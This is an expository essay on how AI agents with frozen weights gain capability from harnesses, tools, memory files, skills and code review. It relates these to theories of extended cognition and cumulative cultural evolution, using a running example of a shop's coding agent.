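# How AI systems gain capability from tools, memory and institutions outside the trained model

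## What it means for capability to lie outside the trained model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that are set in training and don't change in ordinary use. A frozen model is one whose weights stay the same throughout the period under study. A system built around a frozen model can still become more capable, because people, or the system itself as it works, can add things outside the weights, such as a search tool, a file of notes, a written procedure or a piece of code. These additions, which the system uses and which can outlast a single session, are called external artefacts.

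An external artefact can affect a frozen model's output only through the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at once. Each new session starts with a fresh window, so a result that the model worked out last week has no effect today unless some program stored it and puts it back. The software that does this, called the harness or scaffold, also supplies the instructions, offers the tools, handles the session history and runs the control loop, in which the model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and the outcome comes back as new text. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write an agent based on a language model as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H the harness. They divide H into six parts: an interface for observations, a context manager, a control loop, an interface for actions,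 a store for state and artefacts, and a layer for verification and governance. On this definition, an agent's improvement may come from a change to either the model or the harness. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed only the harness, keeping the weights and tasks fixed, and raised the number of solved programming tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169 under a tight context window.

Developers came to this view in stages, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes as a move from weights to context to harness. At first, they improved systems mostly by training larger models or training existing ones further. Even correcting a single outdated fact meant retraining the model or editing its weights, which could damage other abilities. Developers then began to work on the text given to the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, introduced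 in 2020, software searches a collection of documents when a question arrives and copies the relevant passages into the context window. Toolformer (2023) combined training with outside resources, since its developers trained a model to call external tools. More recent work goes into the harness, which includes lasting stores, tool registries, isolated environments for running code and approval steps. None of these layers has replaced the one before it, and Guo and colleagues describe developers who now train planning, tool use and error recovery back into the weights.

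### One coding agent, five tasks

A coding agent receives a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history) and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. It searches, reads, edits and tests the code until it has a change to propose. Suppose a small online shop uses such an agent to work on its software, and the agent's weights stay fixed throughout. The shop's setup resembles those in current products.

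The agent's first task is to fix a rounding error in the shopping basket. The shop's programmers connect a test runner, a program that executes the project's tests and prints which ones fail. The test runner is a tool, meaning something outside the model that the model can call by writing a request, which the harness carries out. The request follows a protocol, an agreed machine-readable format for describing tools, calling them and granting permission to use them. Human programmers wrote the runner and the tests, which stay on disk between sessions. Their output enters the context window, a few lines after each run. *Code as Agent Harness (2026)* points out that tools both widen the range of possible actions and bring in feedback from outside. If the shop deletes the runner, the agent can still write a plausible fix, but it can't find out whether the fix works.

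Next the agent has to change how the shop computes delivery costs, in a repository far larger than its context window. A search tool finds the files that mention delivery, and the harness copies the matching lines into the window. The repository and its search index now serve as a retrieval store, a searchable collection from which relevant passages enter the context. Past programmers wrote most of the repository, and the agent has added its corrected rounding code. Each search result takes up space in the window that the rest of the session also needs. In one run that Lewis documents, the harness cut an old tool result from 26,684 characters to 512 in the model's view and kept the full text in a separate record. Without the index, the agent would have to open files one after another and might fill its window before changing any code.

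During the third task the payment tests keep failing. A programmer explains that they need a local database, and the agent writes this down in a notes file. Such a note is a form of memory, which is a record written during use that the same agent or another one reads later. Anthropic documents a similar setup for its coding agent, Claude Code. People write files with standing instructions for a project, and the agent keeps its own notes based on corrections and preferences. At the start of each session the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to those notes, whichever is less, and the agent opens the longer notes when it needs them. If somebody deletes the shop's note, the agent will run into the same failure in the next session and the programmer will have to explain the fix again.

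After adding three payment methods, the agent has a workable order of steps: start the database, write the connecting code, add tests, update the table of fees, run everything. It saves these steps as a skill, a reusable written procedure or piece of code that an agent loads when a task needs it. Agent Skills, an online specification, defines a skill as a folder with one required text file, which gives a name, a description and instructions. The folder may also contain scripts. Only the name and description enter the context window at the start, and the full instructions follow if the task matches. Zhou and colleagues distinguish skills from tools and protocols by function. A tool makes an operation available, a protocol governs how to describe and call it, and a skill sets out how to carry out a class of tasks with it. Memory supplies the evidence from which somebody can write a skill. If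 the skill were deleted, the agent could still add a fourth payment method, but it would take longer because it would have to work out the steps again, and it would sometimes leave one out.

Finally, a person reviews the fourth payment method before it goes live and notices that nothing tests refunds. She sends the change back and adds a line to the project's standing instructions saying that every payment method needs a refund test. Code review is an institution, meaning a lasting arrangement of rules, roles and checks. A technical standard or a shared registry of skills would be another. The shop's code review exists partly in the repository's settings, which block unreviewed changes, and partly in what the staff expect of each other. It reaches the model through what it produces, chiefly the new line, which the harness loads at the start of every session. (Anthropic recommends adding such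 a line whenever a review catches something that the agent should have known about the codebase.) Without the line, the agent may forget refunds again, but the reviewer will probably catch the mistake. Removing the review would let faults reach customers and deprive the shop of its main source of new lines.

The five additions changed no weights, which has two consequences. First, as *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory (2026)* stresses, a frozen model can reason about stored material but has the acquired capability only while something supplies that material. Without the shop's files, the agent is back where it began. Second, people can inspect, correct and copy what lies outside the model. In *Learning on the Job (2026)*, stores that one frozen model had filled also helped other models. Theories of extended cognition address whether such files are part of the agent or merely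 things it uses.

### The cycle of record and reuse

The note, the skill and the refund rule all came about in the same way. The agent acted, the agent or a person recorded something about the outcome and selected what was worth keeping, the harness retrieved it for a later task, and someone revised it when it proved wrong or incomplete. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents (2025)*, a survey, gives this cycle a compact form. Let Mₜ be the contents of memory at step t and φₜ the material that the agent's work produces at that step, such as tool output, partial plans or feedback. Then

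Mₜ₊₁ = E(F(Mₜ, φₜ))

where F, formation, picks out what may be useful later, and E, evolution, merges it with what memory already holds, settles conflicts and discards entries of little use. When the agent has to act, a retrieval step R selects the part of memory that bears on the current observation oₜ and the task Q, and the model's policy π turns all of this into an action aₜ:

mₜ = R(Mₜ, oₜ, Q)

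aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q)

With frozen weights, the model behind π does not change. The agent can gain from memory only through mₜ, the small excerpt that reaches the context window, so a large store with poor retrieval may help less than a short list of the right facts.

The cycle can fail at every step. Sometimes nobody records the lesson. A correction given only in conversation can be lost at compaction, when the harness replaces a long history with a shorter summary. Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction, but it can't reread a correction that was never saved to a file. The agent can also record the wrong lesson. *SkillFlow (2026)*, a benchmark of agents that write and revise their own skills, found that incorrect early skills continued to harm performance on later tasks.

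Retrieval becomes harder as the store grows, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents (2026)* lists common problems: irrelevant passages, polluted entries, and old lessons that mislead the agent once the kind of task has changed. Even a relevant passage can hurt performance. *REM (2026)* gave five models the same memory for programming tasks. The three weaker models solved slightly more tasks with a stored document, while the two strongest solved fewer under every memory condition. These results suggest that the value of a note depends on the model using it, but most of them rest on a single run per model, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

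Revision is the easiest step to neglect. *SkillZip (2026)* measured skills that agents had revised over five rounds and found that they had grown to about 5.2 times their original length on average, because repeated rules and ever narrower exceptions piled up and no one consolidated them. Each later use of such a skill takes up more of the context window. Facts also go out of date. GitHub (2026) lets its Copilot coding agent's memories expire after 28 days. According to GitHub's documentation, the system also stores each fact about a repository with a pointer to the supporting code and checks that code before using the fact. An expiry date protects against stale notes but also discards some good ones, which matters for any process meant to build up over years.

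### Help, persistence and accumulation

Descriptions of agents that "learn from experience" often run together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that an agent does better on the current task with an artefact than without it. Lewis's comparison supports this kind of claim. Each task began from the same prepared state in both conditions, so work on earlier tasks could not improve performance on later ones.

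A stronger claim is that the benefit persists, so that something kept from one session still helps in another. The benefit of the shop's note about the database persists but doesn't grow, since the note saves one failed test run per session now and will still save only one next year.

Accumulation also requires that later performance exceed earlier performance because the system retained something and built on it. In the shop, the payment skill includes the database note as its first step. Because the skill handles the routine part, the reviewer can turn her attention to refunds. Her rule goes into the next version of the skill, and the agent can later use that version to derive a procedure for subscriptions. Each step would have been harder to reach without the one before. Researchers who study cultural evolution use the term "ratchet" when improvements are preserved like this and become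 the starting point for further ones.

A rising score is weaker evidence of accumulation than it looks, because the score may rise for reasons unrelated to the stored material. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills (2026)* tested an agent that operates desktop software and builds up a library of skills. In one domain, the agent was already well ahead of its baseline during the warm-up, when the library was still empty. *Library Learning Doesn't (2024)* examined two earlier mathematics systems designed to build up libraries of reusable tools, and found that neither directly reused the tools it had learned, even though both systems' scores had risen.

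Stored material may also cause the rise even when later material doesn't build on earlier material. In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave a memory of past episodes to a small helper model that guesses an agent's next step, so that the harness can start on it early. On simulated household tasks, the estimated time saving grew from about 28% to over 50% across 120 episodes, while a helper without memory stayed near 28%. But the main agent acted identically in both conditions. Apart from the record of the helper's own wrong guesses, what went into memory in episode 100 would have been the same if nothing had been stored from the first 99. The gain came from having more separate records. In the shop, by contrast, what the agent and the reviewer write in the third month depends on what they kept from the first, and a study of accumulation has to look for that dependence.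 *SEAR* (2026), on agents that write programs for robots and pass on a library, comes closer because it counts how often later programs import earlier skills. For one model, the advantage from the library went from −26 points in the first seven steps to between +24 and +35 from the 28th step onward. However, most of the material in the study's libraries was never used.

### Which evidence can answer which question

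Work on extended cognition offers conditions under which an external record might belong to the agent that relies on it, and work on cumulative culture and technology offers conditions under which improvements build on each other. Neither can establish that a particular AI system meets those conditions. Experiments that hold the model fixed and change the harness can show that something outside the weights helped. To test whether the help persists, an experiment has to run over a sequence of tasks, with a memory or skill library that carries over from one task to the next. If it also tracks reuse, it can begin to distinguish improvements that build on each other from those that only accumulate. Chains and populations of agents raise the harder question of whether knowledge survives a handoff, in which one agent passes unfinished work or what it has learned to a successor, usually as a short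 text.

Deployed systems show what happens over months of real work with people involved, but the causes are much harder to separate there. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that a team at OpenAI built a software product in five months without writing any code by hand, in roughly a tenth of the time the team estimates manual work would have taken. The company's Codex agent wrote the code, tests and documentation under human direction. This account shows that such an arrangement can work, but not how much the model, the accumulated files and the people each contributed, because nobody built the same product with one of them missing. Such data also can't answer the conceptual question of how much of the theory of cultural evolution applies to a folder of skills, since the theory was developed for creatures that reproduce, vary and die, and a folder does none of these things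 in the ordinary sense.

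## Theories of extended cognition applied to AI systems

When the shop's coding agent loses its notes, skills and standing instructions, one could say that it has lost some tools or that it has lost part of itself. Philosophers of mind have debated the same question about people and their notebooks since the 1990s.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that a part of the world belongs to a cognitive process when it does what we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head. Clark later calls this the parity principle. Their example is the computer game Tetris, in which a player has to judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Rotating the shape 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button, and players do this partly to find out whether the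 shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from cognitive processes to beliefs. In their example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and walks to the same place. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. They argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what a stored memory does for her.

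Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook. Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she first had a belief about her memory and then consulted it, and they think this extra step is just as unnecessary for a man who uses his notebook all day. They also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so walks there. In their view, the two men have different beliefs although nothing in their heads differs.

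This doesn't make every useful object part of a mind. Clark and Chalmers single out several features of Otto's case. He rarely acts on matters the notebook covers without consulting it, he can easily get at the information, and he automatically accepts what he reads. He also put the information there because he had consciously accepted it. Clark and Chalmers call this last requirement arguable, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception. None of the conditions has to be met perfectly. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark, just as Inga can't consult her memory when she is asleep.

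### An agent's memory file under the same conditions

The index to the shop agent's notes meets the criterion of constant availability better than Otto's notebook does, because the agent can't start a session without it. The longer notes meet it less well, because the agent can leave them unopened. Clark and Chalmers count a record's contents less clearly among a person's beliefs if the person often acts without consulting it, and the same applies to an agent that runs the payment tests without opening the note about the database. Two entries in the same memory folder can therefore differ in how clearly they count as the agent's beliefs, depending on whether the harness loads them automatically or leaves the agent to open them.

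Ease of access also varies. A model can use text in its context window directly, but it depends on retrieval for text in a large store. Clark and Chalmers imagine a woman, Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly linked to the rest of her mind. They still credit her with beliefs as long as the information arrives, but they would hesitate if she had to struggle for it with mixed results. A store whose search often returns the wrong passages resembles the second case.

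The condition of ready endorsement conflicts with good engineering. Agents often seem to trust their files much as Otto trusts his notebook, even when the files are wrong, so some developers add checks, such as GitHub's comparison of stored facts with the current code. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark restates the condition as a requirement that retrieved information not usually be subject to critical scrutiny. By that standard, a system that checks its files has a weaker claim to an extended belief than one that doesn't. The condition measures how closely a record is integrated with its user, and close integration is harmful when the record is false.

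The criterion of past endorsement fits worst. The agent wrote the database note, but the reviewer wrote the rule about refunds, and another agent may have written a third entry. Even the database note is a difficult case, because the earlier session did not change the frozen model. Saying that "the same agent" accepted the note last week therefore already treats the file as part of what connects the two sessions. Otto's case doesn't have this problem, because he remains the same person whatever happens to his notebook.

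Otto clearly has a mind, and the conditions determine when a record becomes part of it. A short file that the harness always loads can match Otto's notebook on availability and access, and possibly on endorsement, but that doesn't establish that a frozen model has beliefs for the file to extend.

### Coupling and constitution

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about Clark's position, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is concluding that an object is part of a thinker's cognition because it interacts closely with the thinker. They point out that the neurons leading to a muscle are coupled to it without being part of it.

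Adams and Aizawa argue that whether something is part of cognition depends on the kind of process that goes on inside it. They admit that psychology has no settled theory of what this kind is, but they offer two distinguishing features. First, cognitive processes involve content that isn't derived from convention. The written word "dog" means dogs because English speakers use it that way, whereas a thought about a dog needs no such agreement. Second, cognitive processes follow distinctive causal principles. DVD players and digital cameras also process information, but differently from brains and from one another, so Adams and Aizawa doubt that a science of brains combined with tools would find any laws of its own. They present this as a finding about the actual world, which further evidence could overturn.

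Clark disputes both marks of cognition. Someone who solves a problem by imagining overlapping circles that stand for sets is using symbols with conventional meanings, yet this is surely thought. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention fixes what the circles mean on paper, but a mental image of them may get its meaning differently. They add that nobody could picture a car before cars were invented, but this doesn't make thoughts about cars conventional. Clark's Martian example is harder to dismiss. He imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them later. We would call that storage part of Martian memory, although the words have conventional meanings. On causal principles, Clark suspects that the brain's own mechanisms differ from one another about as much as they differ from processes that run through external objects.

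Adams and Aizawa complain that these replies do not answer the charge of fallacy. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark (2006) responds to the charge directly and attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding. A blog post, *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), quotes a passage in which Clark finds it almost unintelligible to call any single part of a thinking system "cognitive", whether it is a pencil or a neuron. A neuron does not think that 2 + 2 = 4 any more than a pencil does. This weakens the joke, but it leaves open how to decide which parts belong to the thinking system.

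In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams) and Maher deny that the main argument for extended minds commits the fallacy of treating whatever is attached to a mind as part of it. They seem right about Clark and Chalmers, who argue from what the notebook does for Otto, not merely from his being attached to it. Adams and Maher still think the accusation raises a good question about when cognition spreads across a tightly coupled system. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for meaningful activity. A frozen model and its notes seem unlikely to meet that condition, since the shop employs a reviewer to take responsibility for the agent's code.

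Claims about performance do not depend on most of this dispute. Clark and Chalmers observe that removing the external part of a coupled system lowers its competence. Adams and Aizawa can accept this, since they deny only that this makes the part cognitive. How many tasks the agent completes with and without the shop's notes does not depend on whether the notes are part of a mind.

Such a claim needs to specify which system earned the score. A score for a model with its notes is weak evidence about the model alone, or about the same model with somebody else's notes. The objection about causal principles also has some practical use here, as a reason not to assume that a file will behave like a human memory. The shop's file, for example, keeps its exact wording until someone edits it. Constitution matters for other questions, such as Clark and Chalmers's suggestion that interfering with a person's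 surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. That would follow from their view, not from a measured drop in performance.

### Artefacts that change the task

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman's account of external aids doesn't assume that the mind extends into them. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, a shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easier one of recognising items on a page, rather than enlarging the shopper's memory. Similarly, a map lets travellers see spatial relations that they would otherwise have to work out. Norman calls such aids cognitive artefacts. They improve results by putting a problem into a form that a person's existing abilities can handle.

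Zhou and colleagues apply this to three weaknesses of an unaided language model. It loses continuity between sessions, and a memory store lets it recognise retrieved text instead of having to recall the information. It tends to work out a long procedure afresh each time, with varying results, and a skill gives it tested parts to work from. Its exchanges with other programs are brittle when they rely on improvised text, and a protocol gives both sides a fixed format. In the shop, the standing rule about refunds means checking one line instead of having to think of everything a payment method could need.

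The analogy with a shopping list holds only partly for recall. A shopper once knew that the milk had run out, and the list spares her the effort of remembering it. The shop's model never had the fact about the local database in its weights, so the note supplies missing information rather than sparing the model a difficult act of recall. Norman's account fits better where the model could have produced the answer but would sometimes get it wrong, as with the order of steps for a new payment method. A stronger model may therefore need less help with the steps, but it would still have no way to guess the shop's private facts.

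Zhou and colleagues cite Clark and Chalmers but do not adopt their stronger claims about what a mind is. They take from that tradition the idea that the boundary between agent and environment is a design choice that affects performance, and they propose to judge external artefacts by how reliable and governable the resulting system is. This approach makes their claims testable and reveals trade-offs that would fall outside a theory of minds, such as how memory and skills compete for space in the context window.

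### Measuring memory outside the agent

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) quantifies how much internal capacity an external record can replace. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agents change their weights as they learn, so the study concerns how large an agent has to be to learn a task and can't show what a model with fixed weights gains from an external record.

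Their formal notion of an artefact is an observation that guarantees something about the past. If Oₜ is what the agent observes at time t, an observation o is an artefact of a different observation o′ when, for some earlier time s,

P(Oₛ = o′ | Oₜ = o) = 1

In their example, Alice folds down the corner of a page when she stops reading. Whenever she sees the folded corner, she can be certain that she earlier saw the page unfolded. Now take a history H that contains both observations, and let H′ be the same history with the earlier one deleted. Martin and colleagues prove that

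I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof splits the left side into what H′ reveals about the next observation and what the deleted item would add to H′. That addition is zero, because H′ still contains the artefact and the artefact already fixes the deleted item. Alice can drop the earlier sight of the page from her memory and predict just as well.

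They define external memory by comparing an environment with a copy in which noise breaks the guarantee. An agent externalises memory if no agent of the same design, with the same capacity or less, does as well in the copy. Capacity is proportional to the number of weights the agent can adjust. The experiments use a different test, in which a smaller agent with the artefact has to outscore a larger one without it. The difference between their capacities gives an upper bound on the memory the environment supplied. Passing this test would show that an agent meets the definition if scores always rose with capacity, but they did not.

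The agents had to find a goal in a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Each cell displayed a faint pattern of random dots, and an agent saw only an image of the surrounding nine cells. Reaching the goal earned one point and sent the agent back to the start. In some versions the researchers drew something on the floor: the shortest path, a slightly longer one, a path that veered away from the goal, a random walk or a set of geometric landmarks. In another version the agent's own movements left a trail that gradually faded. The table gives the average total reward over 30 runs for the simpler of two designs, linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of pixels.

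| Visible to the agent | 16 weights per action | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

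An agent that could see the shortest path and had 16 weights per action earned more than three times as much as one with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path replaced at most 48 weights per action. The evidence is weaker for landmarks and for the agent's own trail. Agents with 256 weights and one of these aids outscored only one larger competitor, the 400-weight agent without a path, which also happened to do worse than the 256-weight agent without a path. The linear design is also harder to interpret because the researchers limited its capacity by cropping the image, so an agent with fewer weights also saw less of the floor.

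Their other design, a small neural network known as a DQN, always received the full image and gained less. A three-layer network with 16 units per layer earned about 4,313 with the shortest path and 3,658 without it. The misleading path never enabled a smaller network to outperform a larger one. The researchers left the networks out of the fading-trail experiment because standard ones failed to learn when the floor kept changing.

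Most of these artefacts were read-only, including the fixed paths, which the agents could not draw or alter but still benefited from. Without a path, an agent has to learn what to do in up to 169 places that it can tell apart only by faint dots. A path marks the direction with a few pixels in a line, so one simple rule covers many places and the weights have less to store. Random paths and landmarks also helped most of the linear agents, so they weren't simply following lines to the goal. The marks presumably made places easier to tell apart.

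This result fits poorly with the criteria for external memory that Martin and colleagues take from earlier philosophical work, which require a memory to be changeable. They suggest that reading may be more fundamental than writing for learning to navigate, and that the criteria may need revision. One could also conclude that a path drawn by someone else isn't the agent's memory, because it records nothing the agent did and works more like a manual. Much of what surrounds a deployed AI system is similar, including documentation and standing instructions that people wrote. A manual can help everyone who reads it, but later gains build on earlier ones only if somebody revises it.

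Martin and colleagues name two limits of their theory. It requires complete certainty about the past, which few real records provide, and it covers past observations but not past actions, so their paths do not show the direction of travel. They also suggest that performance may come from environments that develop together with the agent, as an alternative to building ever larger agents. Only the fading trail comes close to testing that idea, and its effect was modest.

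### Intelligence as the building of extended mechanisms

Smart and Clowes (2026), in *Building AGI One Word at a Time*, apply the extended view to artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle about as wide a range of cognitive tasks as a person. They propose that such a system could specialize in one task, building extended mechanisms, in which outside resources do part of the cognitive work. This differs from the usual picture, in which the system would master all these tasks inside its own network.

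Smart and Clowes find simple versions of extended cognition in current language models. A model that reasons step by step writes intermediate text that guides what it writes next. A model that can't process images can call a separate vision program, read the result and decide what to ask it next. A model that miscounts the letter "r" in "strawberry", because its input arrives in chunks larger than single letters, can write three lines of code and run them in an interpreter to get the count. All three depend on the model's command of language, and Smart and Clowes also credit language with opening human thought to outside resources. They add that larger models may be better partly because they use their surroundings better, so training a bigger network need not conflict with extending it.

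The account explains breadth well but accumulation less well, since the reasoning text disappears with the session and the letter-counting code is usually thrown away after it runs. If the harness saves that code as a skill, a later program can build on it, but a capacity for improvising mechanisms doesn't guarantee either step. Smart and Clowes argue from examples and don't measure this capacity. One could measure it by giving different models the same tools and comparing what each does with them.

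### Whose cognition is extended

In all these examples, the AI system gains capability. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) instead consider a person who gains it. They define a cognitive extender as an external element that is coupled to someone to enable or improve cognition, and whose positive effect disappears entirely when the element is absent. They write A[E] for a person A extended by a tool E, and distinguish this from A + E, in which the two work together as separate parties, and from E replacing A.

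Their main example is translation. Someone who sends off a novel and gets it back in another language has delegated the work. Someone who knows a little of both languages can leave the easy passages to a translation program, correct its mistakes, and produce a better text than either would alone. This second case is the strongest one for saying that the human's cognition is extended. The person undoubtedly thinks, sets the goal, controls the process, and learns where the program fails, so the claim doesn't depend on whether software has a mind.

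The case for treating software as an extension of its user's mind weakens as the software becomes more autonomous, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold call the tool's lack of autonomy crucial. A coding agent that takes a bug report and returns a finished change looks more like a service that translates a novel for a client. Clark also requires that the user readily endorse what the resource supplies, and he holds that mobile access to Google would fail this test. An agent's code would fail it too when the user is a reviewer whose job is to doubt that code. A programmer who works through a change with the agent line by line comes closer to being extended by it.

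The best argument that tools extend an AI system's own cognition is that the system can work with them without a person taking part between the request and the answer. The model chooses to write code, the interpreter runs it, and the model's next step depends on the output, as a Tetris player's next move depends on what pressing the button shows. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition allows A to be an AI system and E to be another program or even a human being. On this reading, the shop's reviewer is one of the agent's extenders, because the agent's work gets worse when she leaves. Anyone who judges by function will find this argument hard to reject. Adams and Aizawa would first ask whether anything in the model has content that doesn't derive from human convention. If nothing does, then on their view the tools extend only the model's performance, because it has no cognition to extend.

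Both answers can be true of the same office, but they need different tests. To find out whether a person is extended, a researcher takes away the AI and examines what the person can still do. To find out whether the AI system is extended, the researcher removes its files, its tools or its reviewer. The two tests can give opposite results. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that people who rely on an extender may lose skills they once had, so that removing it leaves them less capable than they were before they used it. The shop's agent could build up an excellent skill for adding payment methods while the programmers forget how to do it themselves, and a score for the two together would show only the improvement.

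## Theories of cumulative culture and technology applied to AI systems

If the shop's programmers forget how to add a payment method but the procedure is still in the agent's files, the shop depends on knowledge that none of its staff could quickly reproduce. People have long lived with this kind of dependence, and researchers who study it have theories about how such knowledge grows and how a group can lose it.

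### Inherited knowledge and the ratchet

Many animals learn from one another, but in the 1990s the psychologist Michael Tomasello argued that only humans also accumulate modifications over time. In his account, quoted in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018), someone invents a primitive version of a tool or practice. Others adopt it, perhaps without change for many generations, until somebody improves it, and newcomers then learn the improved version. This is called the ratchet effect, after the device that lets a wheel turn only one way. It fails if nobody invents anything, or if people copy so loosely that an improvement is lost before anyone can add to it.

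The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that human ability rests largely on knowledge that people inherit by learning from others, and much less on individual cleverness. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had earlier illustrated this with the !Kung San, who know how to find water and make arrow poison in the Kalahari, and the Inuit, who know how to live north of the Arctic Circle. The two groups have similar brains, and no individual in either could have worked out all of their group's knowledge alone.

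A frozen model can be compared with a newborn's brain only in part, since the same weights can serve a shop with one set of files and a hospital with another, but training has already put a great deal of written culture into the weights, whereas a newborn has learned none of its group's knowledge. Some researchers doubt that cumulative culture matters as much as Henrich believes. Mesoudi and Thornton mention a school of thought that focuses on traditions a person could have reconstructed alone. Some of an agent's skills are probably like that. If the model can rewrite a procedure from a one-line request, deleting the file does little harm.

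Stored knowledge is also useful without a ratchet. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes writing and other external memory as ways for a society to avoid solving the same problem twice. The shop's note about its database serves this purpose.

### Four core criteria

Definitions of cumulative cultural evolution vary, but Mesoudi and Thornton reduce them to four requirements that they consider necessary and sufficient. The table lists each requirement with a case that fails it and a counterpart in the shop.

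| Requirement | A case that fails it | Counterpart in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Someone produces a new or modified behaviour or artefact | A tradition that nobody alters | The agent writes a payment skill |
| Others acquire it through social learning | An invention that disappears with its inventor | A later session or another agent loads the skill |
| It improves performance | A change of fashion in first names | New payment methods go live with fewer faults |
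| These steps repeat, so that performance improves in sequence | Meerkat pups that learn to eat hard-boiled eggs, with no later refinement | Review adds a refund test, and a later session revises the version that contains it |

Homing pigeons can meet all four criteria. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, one bird learned a route home over 12 flights, then flew it 12 times with an inexperienced partner. The researchers then replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and continued this way for five generations. These chains ended with shorter routes than lone birds or unchanging pairs that flew the route repeatedly. By contrast, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys given a three-stage puzzle failed to build on what they had learned. An AI system that meets the four criteria has therefore matched the pigeons. Their task had a single fixed optimum, the shortest way home, whereas human technology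 has no such end point.

The second requirement, social learning, is hard to apply when the same agent writes a note and later reads it, because the note looks like private memory. Mesoudi and Thornton include the requirement because an innovation would otherwise vanish when the innovator dies or the group disbands. An agent likewise loses its discoveries when a session ends unless it saves them, so a file that carries them into the next session serves the same purpose as social learning. The file is more clearly a form of social learning when a different model reads it, as in *Learning on the Job*.

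Mesoudi and Thornton admit that "repeated" and "sequential" are ambiguous. The helper model in *Speculate with Memory* would meet their criteria for cumulative culture if the terms are read loosely. A stricter reading requires someone to modify an artefact that already contains an earlier modification, and to check for this a researcher needs the version history of the files as well as the scores.

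### Technology as recombination

A skill can meet all four core criteria by getting steadily better at one job. Mesoudi and Thornton list five further features that researchers have observed in human culture but not, so far, in other species:

- Later traits depend on earlier ones, as when mathematicians approached the four-colour problem through a series of partial solutions.
- Lineages branch, as with the bow and the spear-thrower, two ways of launching a projectile.
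- Traits from separate lineages combine.
- A trait takes on a new function. Shipbuilders used iron hinges from cathedral and castle doors to hang rudders.
- An innovation creates needs that did not exist before, as cars did for rubber tyres.

In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur describes a technology as an assembly of components, each itself a technology, that puts some natural phenomenon to use. He argues that inventors make new technologies by combining existing ones, and the results then become components for others. On this view, gradual improvement can't explain every new technology. Engineers could have refined the piston engine indefinitely without arriving at a jet engine, which works on a different principle and combines compressors, combustion chambers and turbines. Patent records fit Arthur's account. Mesoudi and Thornton cite research showing that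 the share of patents that combine two or more earlier ones has risen since 1870.

Both improvement within a lineage and recombination could occur in the shop's tool library. Version one of the payment skill lists the steps, version two adds the refund test, and version three drops a step that a better database tool has made unnecessary. The shop could measure this improvement by counting the faults in each new payment method. The agent recombines tools when it builds a subscription service from the payment skill, an e-mail template and a scheduler that someone wrote for nightly stock reports. None of these parts had to improve, but the scheduler now has a new function, and the subscriptions create a need for a procedure to handle expired cards.

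The number of possible tool combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, but most pairs are useless and many won't fit together. *Cultural Evolution of Cognitive Tools in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Hallgren, 2025) offers a theoretical framework in which each tool has a defined type of input and output, and a graph records which tools depend on which others. If a shop's price tool returns the text "£4.99" and its tax tool accepts only whole pence, the agent needs a converter before it can combine them. Hallgren predicts that a population of agents may change little for long periods and then advance suddenly once a missing prerequisite becomes available. This prediction still needs to be tested.

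Dependence between tools also makes a library fragile, because a fault in the scheduler now affects subscriptions as well as stock reports. The theory of recombination describes only what an agent could build from its existing tools, and an agent that never reuses them, like the two systems in *Library Learning Doesn't*, misses that opportunity.

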